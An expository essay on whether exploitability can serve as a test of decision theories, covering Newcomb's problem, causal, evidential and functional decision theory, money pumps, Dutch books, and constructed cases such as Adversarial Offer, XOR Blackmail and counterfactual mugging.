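# Exploitability as a test of decision theories when every theory can be exploited

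## Decision theories, predictors and the charge of exploitability

A decision theory is a rule that says which options are permissible for an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, with given beliefs and preferences. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, and a common way to attack one is to describe a situation in which anyone who follows it predictably hands over money and gets nothing back. Critics have found such situations for the two oldest rivals, causal and evidential decision theory, and allege them for a newer one, functional decision theory. There is also a general method for constructing, for any theory, a situation in which it does worse than some competitor. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, exploitability shows about a theory.

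### Expected utility and the word "if"

The rules in dispute share a core, the idea of expected utility. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply how good each possible outcome is (its utility) by how probable that outcome is if the agent takes the option, and add up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

The agent then picks the option with the highest total. The "if" matters because the probability of an outcome can depend on which option the agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that there is no point in studying, because the effort is wasted whether the student is going to pass or fail. The student wrongly treats the result as settled regardless of studying. Suppose passing is worth 100, studying costs 10, and studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Then studying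 scores 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying scores 30.

Nobody disputes how to read "if" in this case, because studying causes a pass and is also evidence of one. The dispute is over acts that are evidence of a good outcome but do not cause it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and first discussed in print by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, including that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The dollar amounts represent utility.

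| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor is any party that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, stipulates that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, that it fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, and that it is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. With these payoffs, the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time for the evidential and causal calculations to disagree. Weak predictors of people exist today. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October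 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. If she takes one box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the option is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, that box is 1% likely to be full, so the option is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She should therefore take one box, according to EDT.

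**Causal decision theory (CDT)** tells the agent to choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot affect. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed. If the agent's probability that the box is full is p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal defends two-boxing for any realistic predictor, but he argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts. An agent who cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation would then, he argues, have a causal reason to take one box.

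*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes **functional decision theory (FDT)** as an alternative to CDT and EDT. FDT tells the agent to choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor contains something like a copy of the agent's procedure. When she supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she therefore also supposes a matching forecast. Her expected payoffs are then the same as under EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

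EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in another case, where smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and so does not vary with the output of her decision procedure. Applying FDT requires knowing which facts do vary with that output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no general method for working this out.

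MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) compare the three theories in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Here D is the act, R is the decision rule that produces it, U is utility, and do(·) sets a variable from outside without changing anything upstream of it. If the agent has made no observations, EDT maximises E[U | D = d], CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d)], and FDT maximises E[U | do(R = r)]. Wei Dai proposed a fourth theory, updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy, a mapping from observations to actions, is best according to its prior beliefs.

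### From being poorer to being pumped

Neal observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem. The obvious argument for one-boxing, known as "why ain'cha rich?", is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem happens to reward irrationality, and that the two-boxer made the most of the boxes in front of her. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that EDT's advantage does not generalise. If both boxes are transparent, EDT joins CDT in recommending that the agent take both, since she can see what the second box holds. A good predictor will foresee this, so followers of either theory will usually find the second box empty.

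Newcomb's problem also does not make anyone lose money. The two-boxer leaves with $1,000 that she did not have before. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the case against CDT would be more convincing if a causal decision theorist volunteered to lose money. They note that this does not happen in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who expects the opaque box to be empty will not pay more than $1,000 to play.

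The money pump is an older model for arguments from voluntary loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson describes a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, each time for the prestige, but she prefers C to A because the difference in pay is now large. She starts with A. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. She now has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

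Gustafsson finds this version unconvincing, because a compelling pump must work on an agent who knows the whole set-up in advance, and the exploiter must know no more than she does. A candidate with foresight can reason backwards. She sees that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with A minus the fees. She prefers C to that, so she stops after the first swap, having paid $20 for something she wanted.

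The pump works again if the dean changes the order of his offers. Suppose he first asks for $20 to leave contract A in place and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A, both without a fee. At the last step she would take C. At the middle step she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So at the start she is choosing between B and A minus $20, and she pays the $20. She could have kept A for free by declining every offer.

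A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. It exploits an agent's beliefs as a money pump exploits her preferences. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives a simple example. Someone is 51% confident that a sentence is true and also 51% confident that it is false. She will pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the sentence is true, and $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Together, the bets cost her $1.02 and return exactly $1.

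### The exploitability argument

Critics of decision theories borrow this pattern. A theory is exploitable if, in some possible situation, its followers hand over value they could have kept by declining. The argument from exploitability runs as follows.

1. In some possible situation, whose rules the agent knows, theory T permits a certain choice.
2. That choice lets another party take value from the agent for nothing, although she could have walked away without loss.
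3. A rational agent would not allow this.
4. So T permits something irrational, and T is the wrong theory of rational choice.

Critics use arguments of this form against both CDT and EDT. In Adversarial Offer, a causal decision theorist buys a box at an expected loss. In XOR Blackmail, an evidential decision theorist pays a blackmailer.

"Permits" in the premises is weaker than "requires". If T permits both a losing choice and a safe one, some of its followers never lose, but following T does not by itself protect them from loss. "Take" in premise 2 could refer either to a certain loss or to one that someone who knows how the agent chooses would expect.

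The argument appeals to people who agree on little else because a guaranteed loss can be identified without assigning probabilities. Following the philosopher James Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the rival theories as valuing prospects in the same way but assigning probabilities from different perspectives, so "expected value" means something different in each theory. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential calculation puts one-boxing $979,000 ahead, while the causal calculation puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead, and neither side can refute the other by citing its own figure. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that Dutch books are more persuasive than expected losses for this reason, since EDT and CDT disagree about what "expectations" means.

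They also give a practical reason. A convinced one-boxer might still follow CDT, reasoning that she will almost certainly never meet Newcomb's predictor and so loses almost nothing. That excuse is weaker when someone else can profit from her following CDT, because that person then has a reason to set up the situation.

### Why the test yields no ranking

Premise 1 begins "in some possible situation", and claims of that form are easy to establish when the critic can design the situation around the theory. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct such a situation. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $2,000 if the theory under test forbids taking it, and nothing if the theory permits taking it. If the theory requires taking the transparent box, its followers get $1,000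 and miss $2,000. If it requires taking the opaque box, they get nothing and miss $1,000. Either way, people who follow the opposite rule do better. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend FDT, accept the general point that no decision theory outperforms all others in all settings.

This recipe shows that every theory has a rival that outperforms it, but not that every theory is exploitable. Followers of the theory in Skalse's problem may end up with less than someone else, but they do not pay anyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise observe that problems that simply reward users of a rival theory give no generic way to produce a voluntary loss. The recipe therefore establishes that every theory does badly only if "doing badly" means doing worse than a rival. The claim that every theory loses voluntarily rests on particular cases, which vary in strength.

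The same problem arises on either reading. Suppose a theory fails the test if its followers do badly in at least one situation. If every theory has such a situation, every theory fails, and the test can't distinguish between them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a joke theory whose followers always pick the option whose name comes first alphabetically. That theory gets the same result as CDT. A theory whose followers lose a cent in one bizarre situation also gets the same result as one whose followers quickly go bankrupt in ordinary circumstances.

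The exploitability argument is still valid, but anyone who keeps premise 3 must conclude that every available theory of rational choice is wrong. Dutch book arguments about belief avoid this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, the threat of a sure loss gives someone a reason to obey the probability axioms only insofar as obeying them at least makes it possible to avoid such losses. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, within a restricted class of bets, no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose betting odds obey the axioms. A critic who urges people to abandon CDT because it is exploitable needs to show something similar about the theory they are to adopt instead.

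### What a replacement has to do

For a test to be usable, some theories must pass and others fail, or they must at least receive different scores. The alphabetical rule should score near the bottom.

A method of scoring decision theories must also avoid presupposing that one of them is correct, which is difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories by the average utility their followers would be expected to get over repeated encounters with a problem. A causal decision theorist will object that this average credits one-boxers with a million that their choice did nothing to produce. But if the scorer compares each agent only with what she could have got from the boxes as the predictor left them, the scoring rule itself guarantees that CDT wins Newcomb's problem.

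Finally, the result must bear on what an agent should do. Greene treats the whole dispute as a question about experimental design. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more if we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, but one-boxing theories yield the million if we vary the theory the agent follows and let the prediction respond. Both findings are right. A causal decision theorist can even grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, and still deny that one-boxing is rational afterwards. So anyone who scores theories by how well their followers do needs a further argument to show that the score determines which choice is rational.

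The score also depends on which problems the agents face. Wolfgang Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Whether it pays to be a one-boxer depends on which of the two problems an agent is more likely to face.

There are four main proposals for repairing the test. The first counts only "fair" problems, in which predictors respond to the agent's behaviour regardless of the procedure that produces it. The second, which the 2026 post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests, weights each decision problem by how likely or important it is and compares the weighted totals. The third measures how much an exploiter can expect to take from followers of each theory per encounter, relative to a stated stake. The fourth separates sure losses, which occur in every state of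 the world the agent considers possible, from losses that are merely predictable to someone who knows how the agent chooses.

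## What constructed cases show: being exploited and being outperformed

All four repairs start from constructed cases, which are situations a philosopher designs so that followers of some theory do badly. The cases differ in what they prove. In some, the follower gives something up and gets nothing in return, while in others she only ends up with less than somebody else. Some work even when she understands the whole situation, and others work only if she believes something false.

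### CDT: buying a box at a loss

In Adversarial Offer, devised by Oesterheld and Conitzer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes hold $3. The buyer and seller both believe the forecast is right with probability 0.75. The buyer knows all the rules, and he has no way to randomise his choice that the seller cannot foresee.

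Whichever box the buyer chooses holds money only if the forecast was wrong. The seller therefore collects $1 and pays out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, for a profit of $0.25. The buyer loses the same amount on average and would have lost nothing by declining.

CDT still tells him to buy. He cannot affect the contents of the boxes, so he values each box using the probabilities he held before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy B1 and B2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy nothing. B1 holds money if she expected him to buy B2 or nothing, and B2 holds money if she expected him to buy B1 or nothing. So:

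P(money in B1) + P(money in B2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1

If two probabilities add up to at least 1, at least one of them must be one half or more. By the buyer's own estimate, buying at least one of the boxes is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, while declining is worth $0.

This holds whatever he expects to do. If he is confident that he will buy B1, he thinks B2 is probably full and prefers it. If he is confident that he will decline, he thinks both boxes are probably full. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth only $0.75 in expectation. CDT recommends the purchase even though he can foresee this change of mind. (Oesterheld and Conitzer also make the expected loss certain by selling him, the day before, a chance to opt out.) EDT and FDT both recommend declining, because under either theory the expected value of buying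 either box is −$0.25.

A causal decision theorist could avoid losing money on average by choosing a box with a fair coin whose result the seller can't predict. The seller always fills at least one box, so he would find $3 at least half the time and make at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin. It only allows a toss when the two boxes look equally good, and it equally allows breaking such ties alphabetically. The seller can also discourage tossing by emptying both boxes whenever she sees him reach for a coin. Tossing it and buying then costs him about $1, so CDT recommends choosing a box without it.

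Changing the theory works better than adding a coin, although not every change helps. Some causal decision theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to CDT once the agent knows she will make it. None of the three options here is ratifiable without randomising, so the requirement gives no advice. A more promising change lets the buyer hold several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. B1 is probably empty under one distribution and B2 under another, so both purchases look bad and he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their case devastating for orthodox CDT, but they accept that this version avoids it. The case therefore counts against combining CDT with a single probability distribution,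 which a two-boxer can give up.

### EDT: paying for good news

The corresponding case against EDT is XOR Blackmail, from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if a letter asked her to. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. The letter explains this rule. ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true, here "she has termites" and "she will pay".) Assume for simplicity that the forecast is never wrong.

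Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, it follows that she has no termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it follows that she has termites, and she loses $1,000,000. EDT recommends paying because the loss is smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that knowing in advance that she will pay doesn't change her decision.

The mistake shows up when the cases in which no letter arrives are included.

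| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses $0 |

Willingness to pay affects who receives a letter but not who has termites. If the probability of termites is t, payers lose $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) on average and refusers lose $1,000,000 × t, so being a payer costs $1,000 × (1 − t). *Cheating Death in Damascus* also favors refusing, but it puts the cost of being a payer at a flat $1,000 because its formula includes the payment even when the payer has termites and would not receive a letter.

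The sums are more lopsided in the original version, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An investor faces a letter demanding $100 million and a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million. An investor who would refuse to pay loses $0.6 million on average, while one who would pay loses $100.2 million, nearly all of it in payments made when there was no scandal.

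An evidential decision theorist can object that refusing doesn't avoid a loss, since among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound, so this compares payers in sound houses with refusers in infested ones. Comparing all homeowners, whether or not they receive the letter, avoids this problem and favours refusing.

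The choice of comparison needs a defence, though. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow a given theory, and measuring the result. For homeowners, this gives the figure of $1,000 × (1 − t). In Newcomb's problem, with the theory in place before the forecast, one-boxers get their million. A causal decision theorist who uses this measure against EDT must explain why it doesn't also count against CDT. She may prefer to hold the house and the letter fixed, in which case paying costs exactly $1,000.

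Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, and the predictor did not put the termites there. Some critics are also uneasy about relying so heavily on an exotic predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) give a case without a predictor in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Captors toss a fair coin and will free their prisoner if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. The light is green 90% of the time if the coin landed heads, and red 90% of the time if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he sees red now.

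If he does not pay, he thinks torture is 90% likely. If he does pay, the two rounds must show either red twice or green followed by red. Two reds leave torture 90% likely, since the second adds no information, while green followed by red leaves it 50% likely. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. EDT recommends paying for this lower probability, at a cost of $1 or $2, although the coin has already landed.

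This version depends on a disputed view about how an agent should reason when it doesn't know its place in a sequence. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view, a prisoner who sees red learns only that red appears at least once. Paying is then no longer reassuring, and EDT no longer recommends it. XOR Blackmail has a stranger set-up but doesn't depend on such a view, so it is the more secure of the two cases.

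### FDT: paying a stranger

The case usually cited against FDT comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks the agent for $100, and after heads it gives her $10,000 if she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. UDT recommends paying, as does the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which chooses a whole policy rather than a single act. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. An honest Omega therefore loses $4,950 per payer on average, while a liar who never tosses a coin and never pays out gains $100 each time. If the agent assigns probability h to the mugger being honest, paying is worth $4,950 × h − $100 × (1 − h), which is positive once h exceeds about 2%. Suppose she correctly believes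 that 5% of muggers are honest. She loses $100 to every liar but still gains $152.50 per encounter on average. She loses on average only if she overestimates how many muggers are honest, so the exploit requires a false belief, which the cases against CDT and EDT do not.

That verdict takes the moment before the toss as its baseline. Someone who starts counting after the coin has landed tails will say that the FDT agent gives an honest Omega $100 for nothing. The reason to use the earlier baseline is that responding to each observation separately can leave an agent worse off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the mugging as equivalent to a card game in which a player wants to keep her card secret. If she shows it whenever it is low, hiding it reveals that it is high. A player who follows UDT avoids this by doing whatever her earlier self would have committed to, although that only makes sense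 if her earlier self could foresee the situation.

FDT also allegedly loses in a case that involves no lie. In an example Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a victim's secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. FDT says to refuse. Suppose she mistakenly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so refusing is the better policy. But a refuser who is targeted loses $1,000,000 when paying $1,000 would have prevented it.

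Schwarz calls such advice insane, using a version in which a single payment of $1 would prevent the victim's ruin. By the calculation above, if ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million times. His objection is therefore strongest in a case that will almost never occur. The victim's loss is also not voluntary in the sense used here, since she would lose something either way once the program was running, and the blackmailer gains nothing from her refusal.

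### A case against any theory

These cases were each built around a weakness in one theory. Skalse's two-box case does not depend on such a weakness, because the opaque box contains $2,000 only if the theory being tested, X, forbids taking it, and the agent knows this. The table also covers theories that randomise or permit both boxes.

| What X says | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | Follower of a suitable rival gets |
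|---|---|---|---|
| Take the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Take the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Take the opaque box with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1 | Empty | $1,000 × (1 − p) on average | $1,000 |
| Take either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0, depending on which she takes | $1,000 |

Randomising therefore doesn't help. Followers of a theory that recommends flipping a fair coin earn $500 on average, while followers of a rival theory that recommends always taking the transparent box earn $1,000.

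If X permits taking either box, a follower who takes the transparent one does as well as anyone, but only by luck, because X did not require that choice. (Skalse remarks that the opaque box may hold $2,000 in one version of this case, which conflicts with the rule, since X permits taking that box.) Someone could amend X by adding an instruction for this exact problem, but that would create a new theory, and the builder could fill the boxes based on that theory instead.

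The claim about "any theory" has some limits. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which excludes theories that strictly require ratifiability. Someone must also be able to work out what the theory recommends, so the claim doesn't cover a theory too vague to give a verdict. If a theory's verdict depends on the agent's prior beliefs, whoever builds the case can take those beliefs into account.

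The builder uses theory X to fill the boxes and offers the same boxes to everyone, so nobody has to predict the agent's choice. Offering everyone the same boxes also rules out the usual defence of two-boxing, that one-boxers get richer because they are offered better boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game aimed at FDT, in which the organiser punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. They regard this game as unfair, and Skalse considers whether followers of different theories face the same problem.

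### Adding a price

A critic might try to turn the gain that X's followers miss into a loss by charging for the boxes. Suppose either box costs $1,500 and the agent may decline to buy. She now loses $500 if she takes the transparent box. If she takes the opaque box, she loses $1,500 if X permits taking it and gains $500 if X forbids it.

X can require its followers to decline. They then have $0, the opaque box holds $2,000, and a rival theory's followers make $500 by buying it. X's followers have missed a gain but lost nothing. If the price is below $1,000, X can recommend the transparent box and its followers still profit. Between $1,000 and $2,000, X can recommend declining, and its followers miss a gain of $2,000 minus the price. Above $2,000, nobody can profit. So a theory whose followers know the set-up need not make them lose, whatever the price.

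FDT recommends this because it compares what its followers would end up with under each verdict (−$1,500, −$500 or $0). EDT agrees if the agent treats her own choice as evidence of what EDT recommends. There is no consistent way to describe a CDT agent who knows both the rule and what the opaque box holds. If the box is full, CDT recommends buying it, so by the rule it should have been empty. If it is empty, CDT recommends declining, so by the rule it should have been full.

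She must therefore be unsure of the contents, and CDT recommends buying the opaque box if she is more than 75% confident that it is full. If she buys it, she finds it empty and loses $1,500, but her confidence was misplaced. With less confidence she declines and loses nothing. In Adversarial Offer, however, at least one box holds money whatever the seller forecast, so the buyer can be right about that and still be exploited.

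Some rules are immune to voluntary loss, so not every theory is exploitable in this sense. One such rule is to take an option that guarantees no loss whenever one exists. Its followers can never lose voluntarily, because a loss counts as voluntary only if such an option was available.

It is also a terrible rule. Its followers would turn down a 99% chance of winning $1,000 if the remaining 1% would cost them a dollar. A test that counted only voluntary losses would rank this rule above both CDT and EDT. So if "exploitable" means "open to voluntary loss", the test does not reject every rule, but it passes some that nobody should follow. To rule these out, the test must give some weight to missed gains.

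### Is losing money worse than missing a gain?

Oesterheld and Conitzer think voluntary losses are significantly more problematic, because other people have an incentive to cause them. The seller in Adversarial Offer makes $0.25 per sale on average, and the predictor in XOR Blackmail collects $1,000 from each payer whose house is sound. Newcomb's predictor, in contrast, gives at least $1,000 to every two-boxer, and Skalse's builder receives no money. So someone who wants money has a reason to set up the first two situations but not the other two.

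A natural reply is that a missed gain is also a cost. Average utility, the measure Yudkowsky and Soares use, falls by the same amount whether an agent pays out a sum or fails to collect it. The missed gain can also be much larger than the loss from being exploited. By the evidential calculation, two-boxing in Newcomb's problem costs $979,000, about as much as the average loss on 3.9 million boxes in Adversarial Offer. A causal decision theorist disputes that figure, but someone who accepts it can't dismiss it merely because the agent paid nothing.

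A one-boxer who keeps following CDT can still argue that people would rarely face Newcomb's problem. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez had argued that none of the real-life examples proposed so far is a genuine Newcomb problem, but Neal concludes that people could plausibly face one. Neal's conclusion makes the problem harder to dismiss as fantasy, but it doesn't show that people would face it often enough to matter.

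It is also hard to say what counts as a loss, because the utility scale used by all these theories has no natural zero. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the scale as unique only up to positive affine transformation, so adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Suppose the seller in Adversarial Offer gives every visitor $1 at the door, whether or not he buys. The buyer now gains $0.75 on average and never ends up below his starting point. By the definition of voluntary loss, he is no longer exploited, even though he followed CDT and made the same bad purchase.

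The obvious fix is to compare him with someone who declines and leaves with $1, but this makes the baseline another option rather than the agent's starting point. A one-boxer can then ask why two-boxing shouldn't be compared with one-boxing in the same way. The best answer is that everyone agrees on what declining yields in Adversarial Offer, while the two sides dispute the value of one-boxing. This makes voluntary loss better evidence in an argument between rival theories, but it doesn't make losing a dollar worse for the agent than failing to gain one.

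The table below lists the cases by theory, with t again standing for the probability of termites.

| Theory | Case | Amount lost | Baseline | Does the agent know the set-up? | What the predictor responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Adversarial Offer | $0.25 per purchase on average | Declining | Yes | Which box, if any, the buyer will take |
| EDT | XOR Blackmail | $1,000 per letter; $1,000 × (1 − t) per homeowner on average | Refusing, with the house in the same condition | Yes | Whether she would pay, and whether she has termites |
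| FDT | Counterfactual mugging, honest Omega | $100 after tails; an average gain of $4,950 before the toss | Refusing | Yes | Whether she would pay after tails |
| FDT | Counterfactual mugging, lying mugger | $100 | Refusing | No, if she believes the offer | Nothing; the mugger only has to ask |
| FDT | Blackmail after a mistaken forecast | $999,000 more than paying would have cost | Paying $1,000 | Yes | Whether she would pay |
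| Any theory X that gives a verdict | Skalse's boxes, free | Nothing; misses $1,000 if X requires a single box | Following a suitable rival | Yes | What X permits; nobody forecasts the agent |
| Any theory X that recommends declining | Skalse's boxes at $1,500 each | Nothing; misses $500 | Declining for the loss; a suitable rival for the missed gain | Yes | What X permits; nobody forecasts the agent |

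## Coherence arguments: sure losses and predictable losses

An expected loss counts against a theory only if its defenders accept the expectation. One repair to the exploitability test is therefore to count only sure losses, which occur in every state the agent considers possible. Philosophers call an argument from sure loss a "coherence argument" because such a loss suggests that the agent's choices or beliefs conflict with one another.

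### Sure, expected and foreseeable losses

In Adversarial Offer, a buyer pays $1 for a box that probably doesn't hold $3. The loss isn't sure, because one buyer in four finds the money and leaves $2 richer. Whether the buyer faces an expected loss depends on whose expectation is used. The seller and an evidential decision theorist both value the purchase at −$0.25, while a causal decision theorist values buying at least one of the boxes on offer at $0.50 or more.

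An outsider can predict the loss without assuming that any particular decision theory is correct. If 100 causal decision theorists each buy a box, about 75 will lose a dollar and about 25 will gain two, so the group will lose about $25. A causal decision theorist can accept that total and still deny that any of them chose badly.

A foreseeable loss also proves little by itself. Someone who knows that a raffle ticket is forged can be certain that its buyer will lose what she paid. The buyer thinks the ticket is genuine and has made no mistake in reasoning. Her loss is not a sure loss in the relevant sense, because she thinks the ticket could win.

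Sure losses look neutral between theories for an arithmetical reason. If an option costs $0.20 in every state s, its expected value is

Σ P(s) × (−$0.20) = −$0.20

whatever probabilities P a theory uses, since they add up to 1. CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities to use, but here the choice makes no difference. If another option yields $0 in every state, both theories rank it higher.

### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

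Oesterheld and Conitzer produce a loss of this kind by adding an earlier decision to their case. In Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her forecast on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that he can pay her $0.20 not to offer them. She doesn't try to forecast whether he will pay. The buyer knows all the rules, but he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

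He could refuse both offers and lose nothing, but CDT recommends paying $0.20 to opt out. On Monday he knows that he will buy a box if he gets the chance, and that the box he buys will hold money with probability 0.25. CDT treats his Tuesday choice like any other uncertain event, so not opting out is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Opting out is worth −$0.20, so he pays and loses $0.20 in every state of the world.

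If he had refused, CDT would have valued one of the boxes at $0.50 or more on Tuesday, so his valuation of the purchase would have risen by at least $0.75 overnight without his learning anything. Suppose he thinks on both days that he is equally likely to buy either box, and that the seller expects him to buy one of them. Each box is then 50% likely to be full, because it has a 25% chance if he ends up buying it and a 75% chance if he buys the other. His beliefs are the same on both days, but CDT uses the 25% figure on Monday, for whichever box he will buy, and the 50% figure on Tuesday, because his choice can't affect the contents.

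*Money-Pump Arguments* requires that an exploiter know no more than the agent. A bookmaker who already knows which horse won, for example, can take money from anyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a seller whose scheme relies on a forecast can still meet this requirement, because an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to her without her ever looking inside. She then knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, but she still collects $0.20 on Monday, or makes $0.25 on average on Tuesday if he declines to opt out.

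A harder problem is that the mistake, if there is one, must be buying the box, since paying on Monday is sensible for anyone who expects to buy one. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday and knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The evidence that buying is a mistake is the −$0.25 valuation, which the causal decision theorist rejects on Tuesday. The extra decision shows that he himself accepts that valuation on Monday, when he pays to avoid the purchase.

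### What changes overnight

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books. CDT is a version of expected utility maximisation. A causal decision theorist could dismiss Dutch books altogether, but it would be odd to accept them as arguments for expected utility and reject them as arguments against CDT.

A more specific defence is that choices made at different times need not agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this for some cases. Before the predictor examines the agent in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would affect what goes in the box. After the examination, it recommends taking both boxes. EDT's recommendation also changes when both boxes are transparent. Before the agent looks, committing to one box is evidence that she will find the million. Once she has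 seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so EDT recommends taking both.

In each of these cases, something happens between the two recommendations. In one, the predictor examines the agent, and in the other, the agent looks into the boxes. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday in Opt-Out, so Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that CDT's recommendation changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones.

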